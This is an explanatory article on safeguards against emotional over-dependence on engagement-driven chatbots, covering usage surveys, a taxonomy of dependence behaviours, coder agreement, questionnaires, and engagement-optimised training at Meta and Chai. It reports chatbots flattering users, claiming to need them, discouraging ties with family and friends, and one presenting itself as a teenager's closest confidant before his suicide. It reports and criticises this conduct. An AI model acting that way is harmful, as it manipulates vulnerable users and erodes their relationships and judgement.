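# Safeguards against emotional over-dependence on engagement-driven chatbots, from design to deployment

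## Engagement-driven chatbots and the safeguards in outline

An engagement-driven chatbot is a program that converses in everyday language and whose training, features or business targets reward longer, more frequent or continued use. It uses a large language model, which is software that has learned statistical patterns from large amounts of text and uses them to predict a fitting reply. Many people use these chatbots for company or comfort and report feeling better afterwards. Some come to depend on them in a harmful way, neglecting friends, obligations or their own judgement. Safeguards against this dependence range from early choices about what to build to inspecting stored conversations, and they differ considerably in what they can achieve.

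### What makes a chatbot engagement-driven

Replika, which Luka, Inc. launched in 2017, is a companion app, a chatbot sold mainly for friendship, romance or emotional support. Each user creates a digital companion and adjusts its looks and personality, and the software adapts to what the user discloses. Companion apps put long-term emotional connection first, as Zhang, Li and colleagues explain in *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (2025), and Replika had drawn more than 10 million users by 2023. Because these apps sell the bond itself, a feature that deepens it also serves the business. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a review by JCOTS, the Virginia legislature's technology commission, lists some cruder devices found on chatbot platforms: login streaks, points, unlockable clothes for the avatar, and replies like "I'll miss you" when the user says goodbye.

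ChatGPT, OpenAI's general assistant, is a less obvious case. People mostly use chatbots of this kind to look something up or get work done, and the features that encourage longer use are subtler. JCOTS points to replies that end with a follow-up question, a suggested next step or a teaser. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* that companies that measure success by time spent, message volume and return visits will tend to produce models that flatter and agree, and that remembering personal details between conversations can strengthen attachment further.

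The MIT Media Lab, however, maintained in a joint account with OpenAI that ChatGPT "isn't designed to replace or mimic human relationships", though people may choose to use it that way. JCOTS also grants that a follow-up question can help a newcomer learn what the tool does. Whether a general assistant counts as engagement-driven therefore depends on what its provider actually rewards in training and in its business targets, which outsiders can seldom see.

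General chatbots are a concern too. JCOTS cites a 2025 British survey in which 78% of teenagers who used AI companions said they preferred ChatGPT. It also cites the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that only 5% of people who use AI for emotional support do so through a product marketed for companionship. The type of product still affects how badly things can go. In a study of responses to adolescent mental health emergencies, which JCOTS also cites, general chatbots responded appropriately more than 80% of the time and companion chatbots 22.2% of the time.

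### Reliance, over-dependence and the element of time

Emotional reliance means turning to a chatbot for comfort or to manage feelings. Someone who complains to a chatbot about a bad day and then rings a friend is relying on it, and nothing is wrong. Over-dependence begins when the reliance becomes compulsive or exclusive, or when it weakens the user's own judgement: the same person stops ringing the friend, or can no longer answer a text message without asking the chatbot first. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) draws the line in much the same place, between healthy engagement and signs of exclusive attachment at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. (To count cases, a provider needs a much finer list of behaviours than that.)

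Over-dependence also develops over time, unlike the emergencies that most people picture when they hear of chatbot harm. An acute crisis can be clear from one message. If a user writes that they plan to kill themselves tonight, the need to act immediately is obvious without any history, and the first steps, such as offering a crisis line, are well known. A user who writes that they prefer talking to an AI to talking to people may be joking, tired, or six months into withdrawing from everyone they know, and a reader can't tell which from that message alone.

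Shi and colleagues describe how the slow kind of over-dependence builds up. A worker asks for help with a tense email and, while explaining it, vents some frustration with a colleague. The reply is warm and immediate. The worker now thinks better of the chatbot as a listener, and so is a little more likely to turn to it instead of a person the next time they are upset. Because the chatbot is available at any hour and never tires, each round makes going back to human company feel harder by comparison.

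The paper's main evidence is a 28-day study, run in collaboration with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for five minutes a day. The researchers assigned participants to personal, open-ended or non-personal topics and asked at the start and the end whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. In the personal group, preference for humans fell by 10.3% and preference for AI rose by 11.6%. The open-ended group shifted in the same direction, by 5.4% and 9.5%, while the non-personal group hardly changed. These are stated preferences, as the paper acknowledges, and may not match what people later do. A changed preference also falls far short of over-dependence. The study does show that short daily conversations can measurably shift preferences, even if no single conversation looks alarming.

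The slow harm and the acute one can affect the same person. Adam Raine, aged 16, died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. According to his family's Senate testimony, which Shi and colleagues quote, the output presented the chatbot as a closer confidant than his brother: "And I'm still here. Still listening. Still your friend." A filter that looks for talk of suicide would not flag those words.

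### How many people, and how much harm

The broadest recent figures for the United States come from a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026. About half of adults use chatbots and roughly a quarter use them daily, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues report in *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). Pew's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that 10% of adults use them for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. The share who get emotional support is twice as high among adults under 30, according to Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). Since only half of adults use chatbots, 10% of adults is about a fifth of users, not far from the 25% of users in another national survey that Shi and colleagues cite.

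*The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, gives a much larger figure, 27% of adult internet users in May 2026. Most of the gap comes from the Center's definition, which includes anyone who has used a language model in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, including amusement. Within this group, 66% had used AI to entertain themselves, 32% to discuss their feelings and 20% for company when lonely. Multiplied by 27%, the last two shares come to about 9% and 5% of adult internet users, so the two surveys' results roughly agree when they cover the same uses.

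The Elon survey, directed by Rainie and Husser (2026), is more useful for its data on attachment. Among the 1,000 of these users surveyed, 31% consider their chatbot a friend, 24% would miss it a lot if they could no longer talk to it about personal matters, and 11% would rather have a conversation with AI than with friends or family. Some 27% said their bot at times wants to keep them talking, and 6% said it discourages them from talking with other people. None of these answers alone amounts to over-dependence. But 20% had used AI to assess whether their own use was healthy or dependent, which suggests that some users share researchers' worry about dependence.

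A provider can also estimate attachment from conversations. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that around 0.15% of weekly users had conversations indicating "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment to ChatGPT", and that 0.03% of messages did so. It counted acute crises separately, estimating that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Some people fall into more than one group.

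Gizmodo converted the attachment figures into about 1.2 million people and 5.4 million messages a week, which is consistent with the more than 800 million weekly users reported in Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*. If those people wrote those messages, they averaged four or five each per week, which leaves little evidence for anyone who has to judge messages one at a time.

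OpenAI produced the estimate using its own definition and attached several warnings to it. It calls the analysis initial and expects that the numbers may change materially as its definitions and methods mature. Because the cases are so rare, a small difference in measurement changes the result a lot. Finding a useful share of the real cases also means accepting some false alarms. OpenAI compares this to testing for a rare disease, where even a highly accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. Some of the 1.2 million may therefore have no problem, and the count would miss people whose attachment never shows in what they type.

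OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published that February, gives no newer figure for attachment, although weekly users had passed 900 million by then. By December 2026 OpenAI was reporting 1.2 billion, but Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* points out that this count can include duplicates. Applying the October 2025 rate to 1.2 billion users would give 1.8 million people a week, but that is a guess at the order of magnitude, because both the models and the users have changed since then.

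Ordinary personal use is far more common than attachment. Shi and colleagues put emotional support at about 3% of interactions on ChatGPT and Claude. Life advice, a wider category, makes up about 15% of ChatGPT conversations, according to an internal OpenAI document that The New York Times obtained. Nearly half of those conversations concern relationships and other interpersonal problems (Faisal, 2026, *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals*).

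JCOTS finds growing evidence that chatbot use is associated with dependence, isolation and delusional thinking, some of it pointing to long conversations in particular, but little evidence yet that one causes the other across the population. Most studies are small, short or unrepresentative. One of the most detailed examined over 390,000 messages from 19 people, all of whom had reported severe psychological harm after extended use, so it can show what such conversations contain but not how often they happen. Loneliness could also lead to heavy use. Lonely people are over-represented among those who seek emotional support from AI, so heavy use and loneliness would be correlated to some extent even if chatbots had no effect on anyone.

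A few experiments avoid this problem. Besides the 28-day study, JCOTS describes one that assigned a representative sample of 3,000 people to different kinds of chatbot. Uncritical affirmation from the chatbot made later dealings with humans feel more effortful, and the people who received it were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions. This is causal evidence, but only about satisfaction and effort. The effect in these two studies could appear without anyone becoming compulsively attached.

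Chatbots also help some users. In the Elon survey, 77% said they often or sometimes feel better after talking to AI, and 16% said they feel worse. JCOTS reports studies in which chatbots reduced loneliness, depression and anxiety, mostly over days or weeks. In one trial of a chatbot trained to treat mental health conditions, symptoms had improved after two months, but the gain was negligible after three. Even if the benefit is modest, clumsy safeguards can do harm, because a product that turns away everyone who sounds sad will also turn away the people it was helping.

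### Three stages and six measures

A provider can act at three stages. In the design stage, it decides what the product is for, what counts as success and how far the chatbot should invite users to bond with it. In the development stage, which ends at release, it trains and tests the model. The post-deployment stage begins when the public starts using the product and lasts as long as the product runs.

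In red teaming, which takes place during development, human or automated testers search without a fixed script for ways the chatbot encourages over-dependence. Developers also run release tests, which are fixed sets of cases with a scoring rule. OpenAI, for instance, added a test on unhealthy emotional dependence in an addendum to the GPT-5 system card, the company's published report on the model's tests and safeguards. Language-based harm detection uses a program to find signs of over-dependence in the wording of a conversation. Developers use it to score test conversations before release and to scan real ones afterwards.

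The other four measures are used mainly after deployment. Real-time monitoring detects signs of over-dependence during a conversation, so that the provider can change the next reply or bring in a person. Trend analysis adds up these signs across all users and over weeks or months, and the 0.15% estimate is an early result. In an external audit, people who do not work for the provider examine its tests, data and claims. Analysts and auditors work from interaction logs, which are stored records of what users and the chatbot wrote, and when.

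None of the six measures belongs to the design stage. They mostly gather information, whereas the decisions that make a chatbot engagement-driven, and features such as break reminders and limits on use, come earlier and directly shape what the user experiences. Each measure should therefore be judged by whether it can prevent over-dependence or only record it. A red team's finding protects users only if the developer retrains the model or holds back the release. An alert during a conversation may come when the user has had the habit for months. Trend figures describe people the product has already affected, though they may help protect later users.

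OpenAI's work of October 2025 illustrates how hard it is to settle whether safeguards reduce emotional dependence. The company retrained its model in response to what it had measured, and it estimates that replies falling short of its policy on emotional reliance became about 80% less common in real use. The same announcement gives no figure for whether fewer people became dependent.

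## Defining over-dependence so that it can be measured

To measure whether fewer people are becoming dependent on its chatbot, a provider first has to define dependence. Every later safeguard depends on this definition, because release tests, classifiers and audits all rely on a written description of what to look for. The definition should be broad enough to include people who have quietly stopped seeing their friends, but not so broad that it treats ordinary affection for a chatbot as a problem.

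### Three things a provider can measure

A provider can measure what the model does, what the user does, and what happens to the user's life. The model's behaviour is the easiest to measure and correct, because the provider has every reply and can retrain the model. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), a study of people with AI companions, describes replies in which the companion claimed to need the user or suggested that family and friends would not understand. One companion constantly asked a user for reassurance that she loved him. A provider can object to such replies without knowing anything about the user, but it can't learn much about the user from them, since a person may ignore clingy replies or come to depend on a chatbot whose replies are faultless.

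The user's behaviour is more direct evidence, because over-dependence is a pattern in how someone uses the chatbot. A provider can see how often a user comes back and what they write, but not what they leave out. Someone who describes their grief to a chatbot every night may have nobody else to tell, or may also be telling friends.

The safeguards are meant to prevent changes in the user's life, such as lost sleep or lost friendships, but these are the hardest to measure. The provider has to ask about them, they may show up only after months, and they often have other causes. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed Character.AI users twice, asking what they used the chatbots for and giving them a six-item well-being scale each time. Few providers could do that for every user, so in practice they track behaviour and hope that it indicates harm. They can study whether it does only if they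 record behaviour and harm separately.

### Fourteen behaviours and thirty-five harms

*From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a Taxonomy of Relational Risks that lists reliance and overreliance separately. In research on AI-assisted decisions, overreliance usually means that a user accepted the system's output when it was wrong. Comfort can't be wrong in that sense, and limiting its amount would require deciding how much is too much. Nguyen and colleagues therefore consider the kind of reliance, specifically whether it has become compulsive, exclusive or damaging to the user's autonomy.

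The 14 behaviours come from 44 published studies, and the 35 harms from a separate set of 69. The harms fall into three groups: harm to the individual, such as distress or loss of autonomy; harm to a particular relationship, including the one with the chatbot; and harm to wider social life, such as isolation or divorce. A bad event counts as a relational harm only if the conversation links it to the chatbot, so a user telling the chatbot they are miserable about losing a job does not count.

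Five of the researchers applied the lists to transcripts from adult users of Character.AI and Replika, who had donated them to an earlier study, *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025). They first removed 41 transcripts that consisted only of role-play, because a character's despair is weak evidence of the user's. That left 114 transcripts from 110 people. Three to five coders read each transcript in order and independently marked every user turn with all the codes that applied, taking the surrounding conversation into account. They then reviewed one another's labels and kept only those that a majority supported.

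The table lists the behaviours in plain words, with how many times the coders found each one and how many transcripts it appeared in. The last column is a measure of agreement, explained below.

| Behaviour | What the user does | Times found | Transcripts | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing private life | Discloses personal matters, such as a family conflict | 608 | 35 | 0.710 |
| Genuine companion | Treats the AI as a friend or partner, or as having feelings | 457 | 58 | 0.725 |
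| Parasocial trust | Takes its advice on personal matters as credible | 201 | 22 | 0.797 |
| Emotional dependence | Relies on it for comfort or relief | 178 | 16 | 0.785 |
| Emotional deference | Lets it judge their feelings or make personal decisions | 87 | 13 | 0.803 |
| Role adherence distress | Gets upset when it drops its expected persona | 42 | 8 | 0.743 |
| Emotional contagion | Picks up a mood from its words | 32 | 9 | 0.760 |
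| Attachment distress | Fears losing it or seeing it change | 27 | 2 | 0.687 |
| Identity integration | Describes it as part of who they are | 26 | 3 | 0.764 |
| Distress after conflict | Feels hurt or rejected by it | 24 | 6 | 0.583 |
| Exclusivity claims | Says it understands or supports them as no person does | 16 | 5 | 0.712 |
| Feeling less alone | Says it fills a gap in human company | 7 | 4 | 0.817 |
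| No need to talk to others | Says it reduces their wish for human company | 5 | 5 | 0.663 |
| Compulsive return | Keeps coming back despite trying to stop or knowing the damage | 1 | 1 | 0.531 |

At least one behaviour appeared in 72 of the 114 transcripts (63.2%), and at least one harm in 12 (10.5%). The first figure is not a rate of over-dependence, because the two most common behaviours are telling the chatbot about one's life and treating it as a companion, which is what companion apps are sold for. Nguyen and colleagues hold that no single behaviour establishes dependence or harm. The behaviours closest to "compulsive or exclusive" are at the bottom of the table, and deference, the clearest sign of weakened judgement, appeared in 13 transcripts.

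The behaviours were also unevenly spread. Coders marked 9.8% of all user turns. The median transcript among the 72 had four marked turns, but five transcripts contained 60.7% of all marked turns, and one of those had 294. An average across users would therefore misrepresent both the many who do this occasionally and the few who do it constantly.

The harm figure also needs careful interpretation, because the most common harm by far, "negative emotions" (37 of 117 instances), includes frustration and guilt. One of the 12 people felt bad after realising, while talking to the chatbot, that she shouldn't have mocked her boyfriend's interests, but many would consider that conversation useful. The two lists also overlap, because "dependency" and "attachment" appear among the harms. In 11 of the 25 cases where the coders found emotional dependence alongside a harm, the harm was "dependency", which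 is close to counting the same thing twice.

Other harms are probably undercounted. Coders found no cases of isolation, but people who drift away from their friends seldom tell a chatbot about it. Among the 63 donors whose files had usable dates, the median history covered a tenth of a day, which is too short to show a habit forming.

### How far the coders agreed

If two trained coders can't agree on whether a message shows over-dependence, their labels are not a reliable basis for training a classifier. The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of messages they label the same way, but it is misleading when over-dependence is rare. Suppose two coders read the same 100 messages and each marks one as over-dependent, but not the same one. They agree on 98% of the messages, even though they disagree on every message that either of them marked.

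Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance agreement. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The two coders in the example would score about 0. In the taxonomy study, the median alpha was 0.73 for behaviours and 0.78 for harms, and 34 of the 36 codes for which the researchers could calculate it reached 0.60. These figures measure agreement before the coders discussed their disagreements, and they are respectable for such a subtle task.

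Coders agreed least on compulsive return, with an alpha of 0.531 and raw agreement of 56.2%. Only one instance survived the review, so even that alpha is based on very little data. The behaviour is hard to recognise from text because a coder needs the user to mention having tried to stop, or several sessions that show the attempt failing. The automatic detectors that the team tried on the same data also missed it. A provider has an advantage because it records when every session began, and it can look for compulsive use in those times instead of waiting for users to mention it.

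### Asking users directly

Psychologists usually measure dependence with questionnaires. The LLM-D12 has twelve statements, each rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). Six concern instrumental dependency, meaning reliance on the chatbot for tasks and decisions, such as "Without it, I feel less confident when making decisions". The other six concern relationship dependency, such as "I interact with it as if it were a genuine companion". *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version of the Large Language Model Dependency Scale* (Coşkun Aslan, Uncular and colleagues, 2026) lists all twelve. Several relationship items closely match behaviours in the taxonomy, so a provider could in principle compare what users write to the chatbot with what they report on the questionnaire.

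Most rival scales are modelled on addiction. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency Scale* (Tran, El-Haj and colleagues, 2026) reviews five of them. One takes its 11 items from the psychiatric criteria for addiction, including withdrawal and loss of control, and another adapts a six-item social media scale. Tran and colleagues object that such scales usually rate everyone only by severity, so somebody who uses a chatbot all day to work faster can get the same score as somebody who uses it to cope with loneliness. Their own scale, a Spanish version of the LLM-D12, separates the two, and they add that a high score does not necessarily mean anything is wrong.

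The Turkish and Spanish versions both proved reliable, in the sense that people who agree with one item tend to agree with the others in its group. This doesn't show that the scale identifies people who are worse off. Both studies recruited people who used a chatbot almost daily or felt they relied on one, so their results can't show how common dependence is. *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) instead uses an inventory of emotional bonding in which reliance is one of six parts.

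*Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) compared questionnaires with people's own sense of being dependent. It surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly, and 74 agreed that they were dependent. Yet as a group, these 74 scored on the "disagree" side of every dependence scale in the survey. Their median answer to whether they were emotionally dependent on chatbots was "strongly disagree", the same as the other respondents'.

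Part of the mismatch is probably that the young adults and the scale mean different things by dependence. The young adults mostly described constant use, saving effort, and handing over their learning and decisions, and only five of the 74 used chatbots for anything like companionship. A scale about emotional need would reasonably score them low. But some did describe emotional reliance, including one who felt they had to talk to a chatbot to feel better when anxious. A provider using the usual cut-offs might miss such a person, while one that simply asked "are you dependent?" would mostly identify people worried about relying on chatbots for homework.

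The same survey suggests a signal that is easier to collect. People who described themselves as dependent typically used chatbots several times a day, compared with several times a week for the rest, and their use had grown more. Session length did not distinguish the groups. Providers already have these numbers for every account, but heavy use alone can't distinguish a programmer from a lonely person.

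The addiction framing is in dispute. *People are not becoming "AIholic"* (Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux, 2025) questions whether "ChatGPT addiction" is a valid idea. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) reports that there is no agreed definition and that critics see too little evidence that people's daily functioning suffers. This gives providers a reason to avoid clinical labels and record the behaviour they can observe.

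### What clinicians agree on

Providers often ask clinicians to settle such questions. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that its experts agreed 71–77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable, across replies on mental health, suicide and emotional reliance. The experts were judging the model's behaviour, not diagnosing users.

The agreement rate is also a raw percentage, so its meaning depends on how often the clinicians approved replies, which OpenAI's announcement doesn't include. At the midpoint of 74% agreement, if each clinician approved half of the replies, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, and the chance-corrected score would be 0.48. If each approved 80%, they would agree 68% of the time by chance, and the corrected score would drop to about 0.19.

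In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), Jafari, Rust and colleagues had three psychiatrists rate 360 replies to invented mental health messages. Their agreement ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 on a reliability scale where 0.40 is usually the minimum, and they disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Interviews suggested that they disagreed because one put safety first, another cared most about keeping the person engaged, and the third gave weight to culture. Averaging their ratings would therefore produce a policy that none of them holds.

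Three people are a small sample, and clinicians can be much more reliable. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians using a structured guide to suicide risk reached a reliability of about 0.77. Reliability also seems to depend a good deal on the question. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.80 on whether a reply soothed the user, but only 0.40 on whether it endorsed the user's view. Over-dependence involves many judgements like the second. A provider will get more consistent labels by asking whether a reply discouraged the user from calling a friend than by asking whether it was healthy.

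### Is attachment itself a harm?

Better questions can't settle whether attachment is itself a harm, because that is a disagreement about values. If it is, the nearly one-third of respondents in the Elon University survey who consider their chatbot a friend have already been harmed.

One argument against counting it is that adults may choose their own sources of comfort, and people depend on one another emotionally all the time, as *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) points out. Nguyen and colleagues worry that a label of overreliance can hide assumptions about how people ought to seek support, which would most burden those with few alternatives. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) also reports a benefit, citing a study in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person. In a 21-day trial with 183 people, summarised in *AI Companions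 as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), daily chats with a companion had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships compared with word games, and four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming. Three weeks of assigned chatting is a weak test of deep attachment, but the result is evidence against the idea that everyone who tries a companion gets hooked.

Concern for autonomy can also be a reason to treat emotional dependence as a problem. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* warns that such dependence may reduce a user's ability to decide freely, especially if the provider exploits it. A friend may also have too much influence over someone, but an engagement-driven chatbot is designed to keep the person using it.

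The more common argument for concern is displacement, meaning that people give chatbots time and trust they would otherwise have given each other. *Living with AI Companions* found that sustained use for companionship predicted lower well-being through reduced human interaction. In a survey of 1,131 Character.AI users, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-Being*, found lower well-being among those who used chatbots for companionship, particularly if they used them intensively or disclosed a lot. Heavier use overall was associated with higher well-being, so the purpose of use seems to matter more than the hours spent. Neither result rules out the possibility that people who were already unhappy sought out chatbot companions. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the evidence mixed.

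An experiment by Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, comes closer to establishing cause. They asked people to recall a recent emotional experience and say whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or a human stranger, then randomly assigned them to one or the other for a five-minute text conversation. People rated the AI above the human only if they had asked for an AI. A language model scored the AI's replies as no more empathetic in those conversations, so the difference lay in how people received them, which a provider would have missed by measuring only the model's behaviour.

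Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. The gap appeared regardless of which partner people had initially wanted. This weakens the argument from autonomy, because a preference that five minutes of conversation can change is weak evidence that users have chosen freely.

Based on the group sizes in the paper, about 68% of the people who got the AI had already wanted one, so the conversation hardly changed the share wanting an AI. Among those who got a human, that share fell from about 62% to 45.5%. Most of the gap between the groups therefore came from human contact shifting people's preferences towards humans. This fits a modest form of the displacement argument, in which the loss is mainly the human conversation that didn't happen. But the humans were strangers, participants answered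 straight after the chat, and nobody measured whether they later spoke less to their friends.

On this evidence, attachment is a reason to look further but a poor measure of harm. In the taxonomy data, a provider that flagged every user with any of the 14 behaviours would have flagged 72 transcripts, of which at most 12 contained a recorded harm, even by the study's broad definition. It makes more sense to look for behaviours that recur and appear together, such as companionship with deference and exclusivity claims.

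Measuring over-dependence also requires more than one threshold. Nguyen and colleagues argue that more intrusive responses should require stronger evidence, and that automatic detection alone should never justify a drastic one. Asking a user what they think before offering advice does little harm if the signal was false, but cutting off someone's main source of comfort can do a great deal. They also want users and outside experts to help set the thresholds, since detector accuracy can't determine how much a mistaken interruption matters.

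### One message under each definition

In a sample message from OpenAI's announcement, a user says "that's why" they like talking to AIs "more than real people". Under the taxonomy, a coder would probably mark an exclusivity claim, because the user ranks AI above human company. "No need to talk to others" is doubtful, since someone can prefer a chatbot and still want to see friends. Nothing suggests compulsive return, and there is no harm to record. Before deciding, the coder would have to read what "that's why" refers to earlier in the conversation.

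The case only partly meets OpenAI's definition, because the message contains a hint of exclusive attachment but no evidence that the attachment harms the user. The case can't be scored on the LLM-D12 unless someone gives the user the questionnaire.

Clinicians could also disagree about the model's reply. In OpenAI's example, the reply describes the model as there to add to what people offer, not to replace them, and includes a question about what makes these conversations feel easier. It also includes the line "I can be here anytime". One clinician might consider that line ordinary kindness, while another might recall that *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* lists "I'm here" among the phrases that drew users further into the relationship.

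If the user then says that their flatmates have been unbearable tonight and that they are looking forward to seeing their sister tomorrow, the exclusivity claim looks like a grumble, and the provider should do nothing. If they instead say that they have cancelled on their sister for the third time this month to stay in and chat, and ask the chatbot whether to answer her messages, the conversation also shows deference, a reduced wish for human company and harm to a real relationship. That is enough to count as over-dependence under any of these definitions. If the user cancels on their sister but never mentions it, the provider has only the first message to go on.

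## Design choices: the training objective and how far the chatbot seeks a relationship

A provider may never learn that a user has cancelled plans with their sister, but it knows what it trained the chatbot to do. Before any classifier screens a conversation, the provider has decided which replies to reward in training and how much the chatbot should act like a friend. These decisions affect every user, including those who never type anything alarming, and they can be expensive to change.

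### How engagement enters a model

A language model trained only to predict text has no built-in tendency to keep people talking, but later training can add one. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail how Meta trained the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger for engagement. Meta started from Llama 3.1, its general model, and built 15 versions between January 2024 and April 2025, following much the same steps each time.

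First, an annotator reads a description of the character and the conversation so far, then picks the more engaging of two possible next replies. Meta uses these choices to train a reward model, a second language model that gives any reply a score. If two replies score r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that an annotator would pick the first is 1 / (1 + e^(r₂ − r₁)). This is 50% if the scores are equal and about 88% if the first leads by two points. Training adjusts the scores so that these predictions match the annotators' choices as closely as possible.

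Next, the chat model writes several replies to messages from real users, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. The reward model scores each reply separately, so the score doesn't reflect how the user is doing a month later.

Meta then runs a seven-day A/B test, randomly giving about 10% of users the new version and another 10% the current one. "Breadth" measures how regularly people use the characters, and "depth" measures the amount of use among people who use them at all. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch raised both, breadth by up to 8.8% and depth by up to 19.4%. Meta uses conversations with the new version as material for the next round.

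Meta also tried to learn from users' behavior, such as whether they write back within ten minutes or give a reply a thumbs-up. It ended up using these signals only to help choose training examples, because they were too easy to exploit. Users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery is common, so training directly on thumbs-ups would reward flattery. OpenAI had this problem with its April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

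The twelfth version had a different problem. On user conversations, the reward model scored its replies above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, but depth fell by 2.9% in the live test. Meta now tries to keep the share of replies scored above the predecessor's below 65%. The limit protects the company's engagement figures from a faulty reward model but does nothing for users who are already too attached. The team also checked each version for safety violations and tracked refusals, emoji and preachy tone, among other things. None of the measures that Nie and colleagues list concerns over-dependence, and a reply that suggested ringing a friend might have counted as preachy.

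Chai Research, which runs a companion app, trained a reward model without annotators, using data on whether users kept talking (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023, *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*). In the simplest version, a reply counted as engaging if the user wrote anything after it. For each new message, the chatbot drafted four replies and sent the one that the reward model scored highest. With 12 million training examples, this made the average conversation about 50% longer in live tests, and the best result was 70%. The reward model was tiny by current standards and the labels required no extra work, so any company with enough users could do the same. But people continue conversations for many reasons, including worry and annoyance, and all of them count as success under this label.

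Features outside the training add to the effect. Meta's tenth version could send pictures without being asked, which, along with other improvements, raised breadth by 2.1%. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* interviewed 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with chatbots. One woman found her companion more endearing the more it remembered about her. A man who wanted to leave the companion app Kindroid went back because its companions' faces moved when they talked. Another woman, while visiting her boyfriend, got messages on her phone from her companion asking why she was "with a person and not me right now". Six of the 16 had formed the relationship with a general assistant such as ChatGPT. The researchers recruited mainly through online communities, so the interviews can't show how common these experiences are.

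### Friendliness in measured doses

Interviews also can't show whether a chatbot's behaviour caused the attachment, because people who want a romantic companion may seek out the most affectionate one. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) therefore randomly assigned people to chatbots that differed in how strongly they sought a relationship. The team, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, used a steering vector to vary that behaviour in small steps.

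Each layer of a language model produces long lists of numbers, called activations, which the next layer uses. A steering vector is another list of the same length that pushes the model's replies towards a particular trait when added to the activations at one layer. To find the right vector, the researchers assembled about 16,000 training examples, each with a relationship-seeking reply and a relationship-avoiding one. They then searched for a vector that made the relationship-seeking replies more likely when added and the relationship-avoiding replies more likely when subtracted. They multiply the vector by a number, λ, to set the strength of its effect.

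Written instructions would have been simpler than steering, but users can override them. When simulated users asked the model midway through a conversation to act more like a close friend or more like a plain tool, models that relied on instructions shifted by around four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while steered models hardly changed.

The main trial enrolled 2,028 UK adults to talk with a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Each person's chatbot was set to λ = −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. At −1 it was cold and formal, at 0 it behaved as Llama normally does, and at 1 it was most effusive, displaying emotion and claiming to have had personal experiences. The researchers also randomised whether people discussed emotional topics or UK politics, and whether the chatbot could draw on summaries of their earlier conversations. A separate group of 1,506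 people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

The table compares the two relationship-seeking settings with the two relationship-avoiding ones, on scales from 0 to 100.

| What participants reported | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| The chatbot was engaging | +7.4 |
| The chatbot was likeable | +5.4 |
| The chatbot was helpful | +0.2 (no reliable difference) |
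| They felt understood | +10.3 |
| They felt sad when the week's conversations ended (separation distress) | +6.0 |
| They relied on it | +2.7 |
| It was more like a friend than a tool | +14.5 |
| They would seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

Appeal, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at a moderate level of warmth (λ = 0.5), and the most intense setting put some people off. This is awkward for providers because ordinary models are already fairly close to the peak. The researchers scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that relationship-seeking rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. The median 2025 model corresponded to λ = 0.28.

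Relationship-seeking chatbots also lost some of their appeal over time. In the first session, people rated them 11 points more engaging than relationship-avoiding ones, but by the twentieth the lead was only 4 points. The gap narrowed because people came to find the relationship-avoiding chatbots more engaging and the relationship-seeking ones slightly less so.

Short-term ratings therefore overstate long-term approval. An annotator comparing two replies is always in a position similar to a user's first session, so a reward model may learn a preference nearly three times as large as the one users would have after a month. A seven-day A/B test wouldn't correct this, because at the rate of decline in the trial, the lead would still be around nine points after a week of daily use.

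Measuring retention over a longer period could also mislead, because people's liking for the chatbot and their wish to keep using it diverged. Separation distress rose by 1.9 points a week across all settings, and faster with relationship-seeking chatbots, while the feeling of being understood declined. Most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose access, so some of it may be ordinary sadness at an ending. Still, retention figures don't distinguish a user who comes back on day 30 because stopping feels bad from one who comes back because the chatbot is good.

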